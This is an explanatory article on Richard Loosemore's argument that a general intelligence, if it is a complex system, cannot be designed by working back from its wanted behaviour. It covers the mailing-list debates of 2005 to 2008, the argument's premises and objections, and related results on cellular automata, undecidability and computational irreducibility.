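# The Complex Systems Problem: whether a general intelligence can be designed from the behaviour wanted of it

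## Background: local rules, global behaviour and the AGI debates of 2005 to 2008

The Complex Systems Problem is an argument about how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to handle the whole range of tasks that people can. Richard Loosemore began to set it out in 2005 on a mailing list for people interested in advanced AI. Engineers routinely start from what a machine should do and work out the parts that would do it. Loosemore thought this was very probably impossible for minds. He held that intelligence looks like a complex system, in which many parts interact and the whole shows regularities that no one can derive mathematically from the rules of the parts. If he was right, the usual way of designing a machine would fail for AGI, and the designers would have trouble seeing why.

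### Designing from the wanted result

Top-down design starts from a description of what the finished thing must do and works out mechanisms that will do it. For example, a client might want a small bridge whose main beam rests on a support at each end, spans 10 metres and carries a load of 100 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes, at its middle. The equation for the largest bending moment in such a beam is the load times the span divided by four, which gives 250 kilonewton-metres. If the designer limits the stress in the steel to 125 newtons per square millimetre, dividing the moment by that stress gives a minimum section modulus of 2,000 cubic centimetres. The section modulus measures how well the shape of a beam's cross-section resists bending, and a manufacturer's catalogue lists the beams that qualify. A real design would also allow for the beam's own weight, wind and a margin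 of safety, but the designer has equations for those too, and can use the wanted behaviour to choose a particular beam without building anything first.

Programmers often work the same way. Suppose a program must put any list of numbers in ascending order. Two lists that are already in order are easy to merge by repeatedly moving the smaller of their first numbers to the end of a new list. So the program can split the original list in half, sort each half by the same method and merge the results. The splitting stops at lists of one number, which are already in order. This is merge sort, and a short proof shows that it works on every list, including lists nobody has tried.

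### Local rules and global behaviour

Other systems are easier to describe by starting with their parts. A local rule is a rule for how one part of a system changes in response to the parts it interacts with. Global behaviour is what the whole system does, described without reference to its individual parts. On a busy motorway, the local rule is that each driver slows down when the car in front gets too close. The global behaviour is a traffic jam that drifts backwards along the road while every car in it moves forwards.

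The clearest examples come from cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, with one local rule that updates all the cells at once. The best known is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised and Martin Gardner made famous in his *Scientific American* column in 1970. Its cells are either live or dead, and each has eight neighbours, including diagonals. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives. All other cells die or stay dead. The game involves no chance, and players make no moves after setting the starting pattern.

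A row of three live cells on an otherwise empty grid becomes a column of three after one step. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while the cells at the ends have one each and die. The dead cells directly above and below the middle cell each touch all three live cells, so they become live. No other dead cell touches more than two, so they stay dead. By the same reasoning, the column becomes a row again one step later. This pattern, which players call the blinker, keeps alternating for as long as the game runs.

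The glider has five live cells. Here are its starting position and the next four steps, with live cells marked by a hash:

```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

After four steps the original shape reappears one cell down and one cell to the right. On an empty grid it travels along that diagonal indefinitely. The cells themselves stay where they are and switch on or off according to their neighbours, and the rules contain nothing about five-cell shapes or diagonal travel. The word "glider" refers to a pattern at the global level. People who watched the game run found many such patterns, including glider guns, which are larger and send out a new glider at regular intervals. Loosemore kept a simulation of the game on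 his own computer and used it as his simplest case of global regularities that nobody can derive from local rules.

### The AGI community in the mid-2000s

Loosemore aimed his argument at a small group of people. Mainstream AI had turned in the 1970s and 1980s from general-purpose machines to solutions for particular problems, according to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that Wang (2007) has kept up to date. Calls for general-purpose systems reappeared between about 2004 and 2007. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published a book, also titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, in 2006, and around 40 researchers attended a workshop on the subject that year. They had no common definition of AGI or route to it, but in Wang's account they shared the opinion that intelligence needs to be studied as a whole. Because most AI researchers disagreed, the group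 started its own conferences in 2008 and its own journal in 2009. Wang and Goertzel used "AGI" at the time to mean a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience".

Much of the debate took place on email lists. One was SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", which covered superintelligent AI, transhumanism and threats to human survival. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. A former member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that SL4 split off from an older list called Extropians, that AGI was the biggest of its many wild topics, and that members argued over whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the list, said it would be dangerous. He also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research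 Institute. SL4 had a moderator and expected its members to know the basics. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one. A second list, called agi, drew people who were building their own systems, including Goertzel.

The designs under discussion differed a good deal, and some were logic-based. Loosemore (2014) later called this family "Canonical Logical AI" in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. Such a system has symbols that stand for things in the world, machinery that joins the symbols into statements, a degree of truth for each statement, and operations that carry truth from old statements to new ones. Each symbol has a clear meaning, and none has complex internal machinery that could make combinations of symbols behave unpredictably. A separate part of the program holds the goals and breaks them down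 into steps. Loosemore was a critic writing years later, but parts of his description fit projects of the period. The Cyc team expected to write at least a million facts of common knowledge into its system in a formal language. Wang's NARS was a reasoning system for a machine that never has enough knowledge or computing time, and he built it by extending a formal model one stage at a time.

A second approach was Bayesian. Bayes's theorem gives exactly how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis, and Bayesians took this as the standard for all sound reasoning. The purest Bayesian design was Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives shorter hypotheses more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter subtitled one presentation of it "A mathematical top->down approach".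 He defines perfect performance and derives the agent from that definition. AIXI is uncomputable, so no one can build it, and Hutter went on to define a version with limits on running time and program length.

Goertzel's Novamente combined several methods. Its reasoning component, Probabilistic Logic Networks, mixed probability theory with rules of thumb, because exact calculation would have needed too much computing power. Goertzel's team also planned a component that would evolve programs and a scheme for rationing the system's attention. *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), the workshop volume edited by Goertzel and Wang, describes the project as it stood in 2006. In one chapter the team reports teaching Novamente to play fetch in a simulated world, using only the reasoning component and some simple pattern-finding. In another it describes how the engine should behave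 once all its major processes exist, and calls the account speculative. Loosemore distrusted this second kind of claim, which predicts the behaviour of an unfinished system from the design of its parts.

Some of the people Loosemore was addressing already knew about complexity. Goertzel had been writing about minds as complex systems for years, and his *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997) presented a "comprehensive complex-systems-theoretic theory of mind". Some people at the workshop also did not design from the top down. Another chapter in the volume concerns small neural networks that evolve on a reprogrammable chip, with the aim of connecting tens of thousands of them into an artificial brain. An evolutionary search of that sort leaves much of the detail to trial and selection. Of the camps in the debate, the Bayesians fitted Loosemore's description best, and he criticised them first.

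### The course of the dispute

Little biographical information about Loosemore is on record. In his 2014 paper he gave his affiliation as Mathematical and Physical Sciences at Wells College in Aurora, New York. His other publications include a 2010 chapter, written with T. A. Harley, on how useful brain-localisation data are to cognitive psychology.

In 2005 Loosemore urged the members of SL4, in a message headed "Retrenchment", to take complex systems seriously. Yudkowsky answered that he might, if someone could show him one technical insight from "chaos theory" that helped to predict anything specific. Loosemore (2005) replied on 7 September, in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, that chaos theory has no relevance to AI. By complex systems he meant systems of many simple, adaptive, interacting units. A minority of these systems settle into orderly behaviour that does not seem to follow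 from the rules of the units. He argued that AGI designers see that intelligent behaviour should look Bayesian overall and conclude that the mechanisms inside should also be Bayesian, and that "this jump from local to global is simply not warranted". He compared them to the Ptolemaic astronomers, who could fit any planetary motion by adding more circles but were still wrong about what moved the planets.

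That account of what Yudkowsky believed was partly fair. In the message that Loosemore was answering, Yudkowsky had said that he no longer believed in blind exploration, and wrote, "I understand exactly what I'm doing *before* I do it." As a rule for an AI designer, this is close to the strictest form of top-down design. His reason was safety. He wanted an AI that would be reliably friendly to people, and he did not think anyone would arrive at one by tinkering. But he had also said that he used Bayesian theory to measure intelligence, much as an aircraft designer needs to know how to measure lift, and that measuring lift is different from knowing how to build an aeroplane. That view alone involves no jump from the whole to the parts. Loosemore's objection applies to a further step, in which the designer makes the measure of intelligence the machine's working mechanism. Yudkowsky also allowed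 that he might one day study complexity theory and be astonished that he had ever tried to manage without it.

Loosemore was still arguing the point with him on 8 September. Nearly a year later, on 26 August 2006, he collected his messages and reposted them to the list. *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006) includes a postscript that is not in the message of 7 September and is noticeably more careful. In it he conceded that a full Bayesian AGI need not be complex, and claimed only "overwhelming indications" that it would be. He also denied that he thought AGI impossible. He said he had other approaches in mind but refused to discuss them until people had understood the objection.

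Loosemore stated the problem formally in "Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology", his chapter in the workshop volume, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*. The chapter addresses AI research in general, and its summary drops the quarrel with the Bayesians. Loosemore guards his central claim, calling it "arguable" that intelligent systems must involve some complexity. As a remedy he proposes "theoretical psychology", by which he means systematic experiments on how candidate local mechanisms relate to the performance of the whole system.

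Through 2007 and 2008 he defended the chapter on the agi list, in comments on other people's blogs and in essays on his own website, Susaro. By then he was calling its argument the Complex Systems Problem. He complained repeatedly that readers had misunderstood him. Some of the confusion is understandable, since "complex" already had several technical senses in computer science as well as an everyday one. He increasingly stressed that the argument was conditional, and that if intelligent systems are of a certain kind, then present methods will not produce them. He also stressed that it was about risk, since he thought nobody could establish in advance whether the condition held. Both sides were short-tempered. By his own account, some opponents, above all Yudkowsky, called him a crackpot instead of answering the argument.

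Loosemore stayed on working terms with Goertzel, and the two later wrote a chapter together, "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable" (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2012), whose title shows that Loosemore thought machines could be intelligent. His last full statement of the argument, "The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto", appeared in 2013 in a yearbook on nanotechnology and the brain, although he cites it as a work of 2011. It addressed cognitive scientists rather than AI builders. He argued that if the human mind is even partly a complex system, researchers who look for the best model of each mental ability separately will produce models that never fit together into one theory.

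## The argument step by step

Loosemore restated the argument many times between 2005 and 2008. The wording shifted, but the steps stayed much the same:

1. When the parts of a system interact in certain tangled ways, the whole usually shows some regularities that nobody can derive from the local rules.
2. A working general intelligence would have parts that interact in these ways.
3. Where nobody can derive the behaviour from the rules, nobody can derive the rules from the behaviour either.
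4. AI researchers choose their mechanisms by working back from the behaviour they want.
5. Their method will therefore probably fail.

### What each premise depends on

To explain premise 1, Loosemore described an imaginary network of computers, in a passage that a blogger copied into *Reducing AGI complexity* (2007). Each machine communicates with about ten neighbours and keeps five numbers, which it updates by a deliberately messy rule. It might pick two neighbours at random, pull one of its own numbers towards the average of two of theirs from twenty minutes ago, and drop the whole procedure for the day if neighbours 5 and 7 have the same value. In some of these networks the numbers would fluctuate at random, as most people would expect. In others, waves might run through one set of numbers, and two waves that met might form a vortex lasting exactly twenty minutes. No mathematician could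 derive the vortices from the updating rule. Loosemore called this a "Global-Local Disconnect". He thought that even the biggest supercomputer in the world would not be complex at all if it followed a well-behaved algorithm.

Loosemore said that he made up the waves and vortices, so the network illustrates the premise but is not evidence for it. The evidence has to come from real systems, and his estimates of how many of them are orderly varied. In his SL4 message of 7 September 2005, he wrote that systems of many adaptive units usually behave chaotically, that some freeze, and that only a subset becomes orderly. In the passage about the network, he described the orderly ones as "a noticeably large number". The argument can still hold if premise 1 covers only the orderly systems. An intelligent machine would have to be one of those, because a chaotic or frozen machine could not do anything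 useful.

The word "some" in premise 1 causes more trouble, because the conclusion follows only if intelligence itself is one of the regularities that nobody can derive. Nobody can predict which move a strong chess program will choose in a new position without running it or something like it, but its programmers can prove that the move will be legal. Michael Wilson, who was working on AGI and sided with Yudkowsky, wrote in September 2005, in the SL4 debate that Loosemore had started, that a system can be complex in some respects and not in others, and that plenty of existing technology is like this.

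Premise 2 has to cover every design that could work, not just the human brain. Wilson accepted that the brain is complex but thought this had little bearing on how to build an AGI whose goals people could verify. Loosemore's case for the wider claim rests on learning. In his message of 8 September 2005, he allowed that the core of a Bayesian design might be as predictable as an ordinary program. He expected the complexity to come from the machinery around the core, which would have to form new concepts, connect them to things in the world and control the machine's senses and movements. He also liked to quote Goertzel, who had said that complexity "presents a major issue for AGI systems". Goertzel conceded less than premise 2 requires, since engineers can sometimes avoid or contain a major issue.

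Premise 3 reverses premise 1 and does not follow automatically from it. On the agi list, Loosemore described explanation as guessing a low-level mechanism from the high-level behaviour, then testing the guess by working from the mechanism back up to the behaviour. He wanted to apply this to engineering as well as science. If a designer cannot do the test on paper, a proposed mechanism remains a guess until someone builds and runs it.

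But designers need to understand only the system they pick. No general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it sorts lists correctly, but merge sort can be proved correct because its steps are easy to reason about. Wilson and Yudkowsky hoped to do something similar for minds. Premise 3 does not rule this out, but Premise 2 does if it is true, because then every workable mind has tangled parts. Even in tangled systems, people may be able to find rules that they cannot derive, as farmers did when they bred faster horses for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

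For this reason the argument also needs premise 4, that AI researchers rely on derivation. In October 2005 Wilson told Loosemore that many of them did not. He gave the example of Douglas Lenat, who tried hundreds of handwritten rules and many changes of structure to find a working version of Eurisko, a program that modified its own rules of thumb. Wilson thought most researchers fell back on trial and error when a system disappointed them. Loosemore had demanded one example of someone systematically varying the local mechanisms of complete AGI systems. Wilson replied that nobody could meet that standard because nobody had built a complete AGI.

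Eurisko alone refutes premise 4 as a statement about all AI research. A more plausible, narrower version is that researchers reason their way to a first design and then experiment with variations on it. For the conclusion to follow from this version, Loosemore must also show that there may be no working design anywhere near the first one. Three years later, he invented the concept-builder example to try to make that believable.

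### Bayesian reasoning as description and as mechanism

Loosemore's complaint about the Bayesians was that they mistook a description of good reasoning for the mechanism that produces it. The difference is easiest to see in a small case. Suppose that one patient in a hundred has a certain illness, and that a test detects 90 per cent of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 patients, 9 of the 10 who are ill will test positive, and so will 99 of the 990 who are healthy. A patient with a positive test therefore has a 9 in 108 chance of being ill, or one in twelve. Bayes's theorem gives this answer directly:

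P(ill | positive) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 1/12

An experienced doctor might also say "about one in twelve" after remembering how earlier patients turned out, without multiplying anything. The theorem would describe the answer correctly, but it would not be how the doctor reached that answer.

The comparison with Ptolemy is a stronger form of the same complaint. An epicycle is a small circle whose centre travels around a larger one. Enough epicycles will match any planet's path, so a good match is no evidence that planets move that way. Yudkowsky had offered to describe how AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, would handle any three subtleties of real-world intelligence with infinite computing power. Loosemore answered that the Ptolemaic astronomers could have made the same offer with an infinite number of epicycles.

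Yudkowsky thought the comparison was the wrong way round. In the reply that Loosemore quoted on 8 September, he said ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler. If planets moved in ellipses that took too much computation to work out, astronomers might have to approximate them with epicycles, but they would do it better if they knew the real paths were ellipses. He was comparing the ellipses to exact Bayesian reasoning, and the epicycles to the less computationally demanding methods that a real machine would have to use.

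Yudkowsky and Loosemore were talking about different things. Yudkowsky's ellipse stands for the right answer, which a practical method should approach. Loosemore was asking what goes on inside the machine. An ellipse, like an epicycle, only describes a planet's path and does not explain the mechanism, which is gravity. Newton started from the ellipses and proved that a force towards the Sun that keeps a planet on such a path must weaken with the square of the distance. So in at least one famous case, someone did work back from a global regularity to the rule behind it. Loosemore could rightly reply that one planet going around the Sun is a very simple system. But then the history of astronomy supports only his warning about confusing descriptions with mechanisms. The claim that nobody can work back from a description of a mind to its mechanism still depends on premises 1 and 2.

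Loosemore also compared himself to Copernicus. He quoted an astronomy textbook which says that no observation of the time favoured Copernicus over Ptolemy, and that Copernicus's model needed at least as many circles. Copernicus could appeal only to simplicity and elegance, and Loosemore said his own argument was similar. A complete Bayesian AGI would be Bayesian both in its local mechanisms and in its overall behaviour. Loosemore said researchers had studied vast numbers of complex systems and had never seen one with the same behaviour at both levels. He called such a machine "an utter freak of a complex system" and said people should not expect one.

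This argument assumes that the machine would be a complex system, which is the point in dispute. In ordinary software, the levels often match. Merge sort, for example, orders a list by ordering its sublists and merging them, so the parts do the same job as the whole. Wilson had something similar in mind when he wrote that designers could restrict how components interact, so that any combination of rational components would itself be rational. He admitted that doing this while keeping the system fast enough to use would be hard. He was working on a demonstration but had none to show, and Loosemore was entitled to ask for one.

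### Measuring lift and building a wing

Yudkowsky's other answer was to compare Bayesian theory to a measure of lift. In the standard equation, lift is half the density of the air multiplied by the area of the wing, the square of its speed and a coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and angle. At sea level, a wing of 16 square metres moving at 60 metres per second needs a coefficient of about 0.4 to hold up 1,400 kilograms. Wings of many different shapes can reach that figure, so a builder can use the equation to check whether a wing is good enough but still has to choose the shape.

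Yudkowsky's earlier design suggests that he did use Bayesian theory only as a measure. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) divided the mind into many specialised, interdependent processes on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He called the whole a "complex supersystem", which is very different from one Bayesian rule repeated throughout a machine.

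Yudkowsky did not always distinguish the measure from the mechanism so clearly. In a playful passage about a secret "Bayes Council", he wrote of seeing through the untidy surface of a cognitive process "to the Bayesian structure underneath", and said that all cognition must be Bayesian. He may have meant only that any method of thinking works to the extent that its results come close to the Bayesian ones. A reader could also take him to mean that the structure is physically present in the process, which is how Loosemore read the Bayesians.

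Even the milder reading leaves a practical problem, which a later dialogue, *Against strong bayesianism*, raises. One speaker says that most good reasoning is some approximation to Bayesianism. The other tries to follow this as advice but can't, because an ideal Bayesian has already drawn every consequence from its old evidence and never needs to go back to it, whereas a person often learns something by thinking again about familiar facts. The first speaker replies that the rule against using old evidence applies only to someone who has finished drawing the consequences. This is fair, but no real reasoner ever finishes. A machine with limited time therefore needs procedures that the ideal does not contain, and the designer has to get them from somewhere else. Loosemore was right about that, but it does not follow that those procedures must be tangled or impossible to analyse.

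### The concept-builder example

In June 2008 Loosemore tried to show the agi list how the problem might affect a real project. He asked readers to suppose evolution had built minds out of "concept-builder" units. In his example, each unit is in a permanent battle with the others, most are asleep at any moment, and some produce new units or become obsessed with what a small group of other units is doing.

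In Loosemore's story, the mind works because of the fighting. He compared it to an ecology, where the balance between species comes from competition. Without some of the apparently pointless mechanisms, the system's intelligence would collapse. A researcher who looked inside might miss this, because they would also see order. One unit would seem to stand for "chair", another for "upside-down" and another for "desperation", and when units produced a new one, it would look like two ideas combining into a third. The researcher might conclude that the fighting was waste left over from evolution, and build a tidy version in which every unit has an exact meaning and new concepts form by clear rules.

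He thought the mess could be small, with 99 per cent of the system understandable and 1 per cent serving no visible purpose. This version of the argument is more interesting than a claim that minds are chaos, because the researcher would really understand the 99 per cent and be encouraged by it.

Loosemore thought the designer would then have three choices:

- Build the tidy version and hope that it works. In the situation he described, it never will.
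- Build the tidy version and look for the missing ingredient. Nothing about the ingredient's purpose would tell the designer what it looks like, so the designer would have to go through all possible mechanisms. There might also be no ingredient that could rescue the tidy version.
- Build something as close as possible to the human cognitive system, where evolution has already done the searching, and adjust it from there.

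He said many AI researchers had chosen to build the tidy version and hope it worked. He counted Goertzel among the more enlightened ones who would look for what was missing. He himself preferred to stay close to the human system.

The size of the missing part matters much less than whether partial success gives the designer any information. Suppose the last 1 per cent consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions. If every wrong combination fails equally badly, the designer may have to build 2²⁰ versions, a little over a million. With 100 decisions, the number has 31 digits. But if each correct decision makes the system slightly better whatever the others are, the designer can change one at a time and keep the improvements, so 20 decisions take at most 21 tests. Loosemore stipulated that there was "no relationship at all" between what the designer wants and what the mechanisms look like, which shows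 that a hopeless search is possible but not how likely it is.

His reference to evolution makes the stipulation harder to accept, since natural selection also depends on partial success. Versions of the fighting units must have been useful to animals long before people existed. Loosemore could answer that evolution improved one messy system into another, and that no such path has to start from the tidy version. That would be a good reason to stay close to the human design, but if the crucial 1 per cent has no visible purpose, someone copying the human mind may leave it out too. One member of the list pointed out that a monkey's brain is already close to ours. Loosemore said that copying would work only if the designer got close enough for adjustment to do the rest, and he had no way of saying how close that was.

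*Reducing AGI complexity* recommends dealing with the problem by adding complexity gradually, checking every step, and building narrow systems before general ones. Loosemore's answer, which the same blogger quoted, was that the effects of complexity can be "very quiet" in a small system and do their damage only when its mechanisms for learning and building symbols run freely at full scale. A machine could pass every early test and then gradually drift "into imbecility" once left to run by itself. This is possible, and engineers in other fields know similar problems, but Loosemore gave no example of it in an AI system. The blogger still proposed copying the brain's high-level patterns on top of a more understandable low-level design, which is the mistake the researcher makes in the concept-builder story.

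### Impossibility and risk

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that complexity makes AGI impossible. They say human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can build mathematical models of such systems that run on a computer. Loosemore's strong claim was only that people cannot design an AGI by working back from the behaviour they want, and he usually attached a condition to it. In the 2006 postscript, he said it would be "extraordinarily interesting" if a full Bayesian AGI turned out not to be complex.

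In June 2008 he argued that the risk of failure was so high that researchers should assume the worst. He did not say that intelligent systems were definitely complex, or that ignoring complexity would definitely be catastrophic. He also said that nobody would ever be able to work out the exact risk, so researchers would have to decide without knowing it.

There is some tension here, because it takes at least a rough estimate to know that a risk is high. Still, people can act sensibly on rough estimates. Let *p* be the probability that Loosemore is right about intelligence. Suppose that ordinary design never succeeds if he is right and succeeds with probability *a* if he is wrong. A rival method succeeds with probability *b* if he is right and *c* if he is wrong. The overall chance of success is then (1 − *p*)*a* for ordinary design and *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c* for the rival. If *a* is larger than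 *c*, the rival is the better bet when

*p* > (*a* − *c*) / (*a* − *c* + *b*)

Suppose ordinary design has a 50 per cent chance of success if Loosemore is wrong, and the rival has a 30 per cent chance either way. The rival is then better whenever *p* is above 40 per cent. If the rival's chance is only 5 per cent, it is better only when *p* is above 90 per cent. Someone who can say only that *p* is between 50 and 85 per cent should switch to the rival in the first case and keep to ordinary design in the second.

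A risk of unknown size can justify a change of method, but only if there is some reason to think the new method would work. In October 2005, Loosemore finally described one of his alternatives, which involved testing about 100 designs a week. Wilson told him that designs produced that quickly would have to be very simple or very similar to one another. Loosemore also has as large a space of possible designs to search as anyone else.

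The two sides also meant different things by success. Wilson agreed that people might build an AI through "emergence", with enough computing power, neuroscience or luck, but he thought this would be a terrible idea because the result would probably be hostile to human goals. On that view, a method that produces an AGI nobody can vouch for has not succeeded, which changes the result of the calculation above.

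The advice to assume the worst is also weak more generally, because supporters of almost any method could give it. Someone might argue that intelligence may depend on quantum effects in the brain, and that everyone should switch to quantum computers because nobody can exclude this before building a mind without them. Someone else might say the same about giving the machine a body, or bringing it up in a family. Researchers cannot follow all of this advice, so they have to ask which possibility has the best evidence. For Loosemore's, that means the evidence for premises 1 and 2. A research field can also divide its efforts, because it needs only one method to work. The uncertainty that Loosemore described is therefore a good reason for some people to try something different, but not for everyone to abandon ordinary design.

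The argument also depends on four premises all being true. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* gives further reasons for caution about conclusions that rest on chains of uncertain premises, because a single new piece of information can change several steps at once and there may be good objections that nobody has thought of yet. The same caution applies to Loosemore's opponents, because the belief that a tidy design will scale up to human intelligence also rests on several claims that nobody had shown to be true by 2008.

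Loosemore was too quick to say that researchers would have to decide without knowing anything about the risk. They might never learn its exact size, but they could learn something about it from smaller systems. In August 2005 Phil Goetz, who took part in the same SL4 debate as Loosemore, listed some results that complexity science might produce. One was that the ratio of exploring new hypotheses to exploiting confirmed ones might have two critical values, one separating static systems from dynamic ones and the other separating dynamic systems from unstable ones. Yudkowsky said that Goetz was making things up, but that these were decent examples of what he was looking for. If someone found such thresholds in small learning systems, and they stayed the same as the systems grew, designers would have some warning of the quiet failures that Loosemore feared. If the thresholds changed unpredictably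 with each increase in size, his estimate of the risk would look much more plausible.

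## What it means that global behaviour cannot be derived from local rules

Premise 1 depends on what "nobody can derive" means. It might mean that the derivation is very long, that small errors ruin it, that no method exists, that the only method is to run the system and watch, or just that nobody has found a method yet. In 2006 Loosemore drew on several of these meanings. He wrote that the regularities "do not appear to be derivable", appealed to the doubts about mathematics that followed Gödel's work, and compared complex systems to differential equations that experts consider hopeless. Some of these obstacles are permanent and others can be overcome with a good idea, so it matters which of them an AGI designer would face.

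### Complicated systems and chaotic systems

A system is complicated if it takes a long description to specify its parts and how they fit together. Loosemore wrote "Complex" with a capital C to distinguish his meaning from this one. A circuit that adds two 64-digit binary numbers is a modest example of a complicated system. In its simplest form it has 64 units in a row, each made of five logic gates. Each unit adds two digits and a carry from the unit beside it, produces one digit of the answer and passes on a carry. There are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of numbers, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to test. But the proof that the circuit always works takes only a few lines, because the circuit uses the same method as children adding on paper, one column at a time. More units would make the circuit more complicated without making the proof any harder.

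A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially until forecasts fail. For example, take a number between 0 and 1, double it, keep only the fractional part, and repeat. An error of one millionth doubles at every step and is as large as the whole range after 20 steps, so we can't forecast any further from a measurement with that error. If we know the starting number exactly, however, we can calculate any step directly, because the result after *n* steps is the fractional part of 2ⁿ times the starting number. Starting from one third, the results alternate between two thirds and one third, so step 1,001 gives two thirds.

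Chaos therefore limits forecasts that start from imperfect measurements, but programmers know the exact starting state of their programs, and players of the Game of Life know the state of every cell. A machine that learns from the world is harder to forecast, because its designer does not know exactly what inputs it will receive. But this is also true of very simple learning machines, and Loosemore did not base his argument on it.

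### Questions with no general method of solution

A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The classic example, which Alan Turing gave in 1936, is whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always determine this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H's result is that it would stop, D runs for ever; otherwise, D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of H's result, so no program H can be correct in every case.

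The same difficulty arises in the Game of Life because people can build a computer inside it. The best-known glider gun sends out a glider every 30 steps, and a builder can treat a glider as a 1 and a gap in the stream as a 0. Two gliders that meet at right angles with the right timing destroy each other. If an unbroken stream crosses a stream that carries data, each data glider removes one glider from the unbroken stream and each gap lets one through. The stream that comes out carries the data with its 1s and 0s swapped, so the crossing is a NOT gate. Similar arrangements make AND and OR gates, and the three gates together are enough to build any logic circuit.

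A computer that can run every program also needs unlimited memory. Conway's design stored a number as the distance between the machine and a small block of live cells, and changed the number by using groups of gliders to push the block away or pull it back. He also worked out how the machine could destroy itself and leave an empty grid when its program stopped. If we had a general method for predicting whether Life patterns die out, we could therefore use it to determine whether any program stops, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

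Some individual patterns can still be analysed. For example, it is easy to prove that a blinker on an empty grid never dies out. Questions about a fixed number of steps are also decidable, because we can run the pattern for that many steps and check. A similar distinction applies to the Collatz conjecture in arithmetic, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) recalls that Conway proved in 1972 that a family of similar rules can imitate any computer, which makes the family's behaviour undecidable. His result does not settle the Collatz conjecture, which involves only one member of the family. Similarly, a theorem about all possible minds would not settle whether people can analyse one particular AGI design.

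### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, who began a systematic study of the simplest cellular automata in the early 1980s, described a different obstacle. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after *n* steps with much less work than running it for *n* steps. The state can still always be found by running the process.

Wolfram's main examples are the elementary cellular automata. Each is a single row of black and white cells, and a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Wolfram numbered each rule by reading its eight outcomes as a binary number. Under rule 22, a cell is black at the next step if exactly one of the three cells is black now. Rule 30 differs in only one outcome, because a cell is also black at the next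 step if it and its right neighbour are black now and its left neighbour is white. Starting from one black cell, rule 22 grows a regular nested pattern, while rule 30 grows a triangle with stripes down its left side and apparent disorder on its right.

*Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves an exact formula for the number of black cells rule 22 produces at any step. If half the step number, rounded down, has k 1s in binary, the row contains 2^k black cells, or 3 × 2^k if the step number is odd. For step 1,000,000, half is 500,000, which has seven 1s in binary, so the row contains 128 black cells. Running the rule that far would take about a trillion cell updates. The paper gives no such formula for rule 30, which differs from rule 22 in only one of eight outcomes, and as far as anyone knows, that change is enough to remove the shortcut.

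Nobody has proved that rule 30, the most famous example of an irreducible process, is irreducible. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered prizes for solving three problems about the column directly below the rule's starting cell. One is whether computing the *n*th cell always takes at least order *n* effort. Running the rule takes about *n*² updates, so even if the answer is yes, a much faster method could exist. All three problems were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a hobby project's page about the prizes. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) looks for compact descriptions of rule 30's diagonals, one of which passes through each cell of the column. It gives a way to evaluate such a description quickly once it is supplied, but does not establish a minimum effort for computing a cell.

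It is also hard to say what such a proof would have to show. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) considers several definitions of irreducibility and rejects most of them. One definition calls a process irreducible if every method of computing its result must go through exactly the same states. A program could avoid meeting this definition by using slightly altered states and correcting only the last one, although it would save no time. A definition based on the information in each state also fails, because it would count as irreducible an automaton that only adds one black cell at each end of a line.

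In the definition Zwirn and Delahaye preferred, a method may work with altered states as long as a quick calculation can recover the true state at each step. A process is irreducible if every method of computing its *n*th state has to go through a sequence of such states. They proved that no method can compute the *n*th state of an irreducible process faster than the process itself reaches it. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) lists rule 110, another elementary automaton, as a candidate that still needs a rigorous proof. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites a finding by Reisinger and colleagues that irreducibility seems to depend on how someone represents the problem.

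The limits on prediction are better established for systems that can run any program. Zwirn and Delahaye showed that no one can speed up a universal computer by more than a small factor across all its programs. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 can run any program. Life can too, so no method could take drastic shortcuts for every starting pattern in either system. Shortcuts could still exist for many patterns. For example, a lone glider in Life moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so a player can work out at once that it will have moved a million cells after four million steps.

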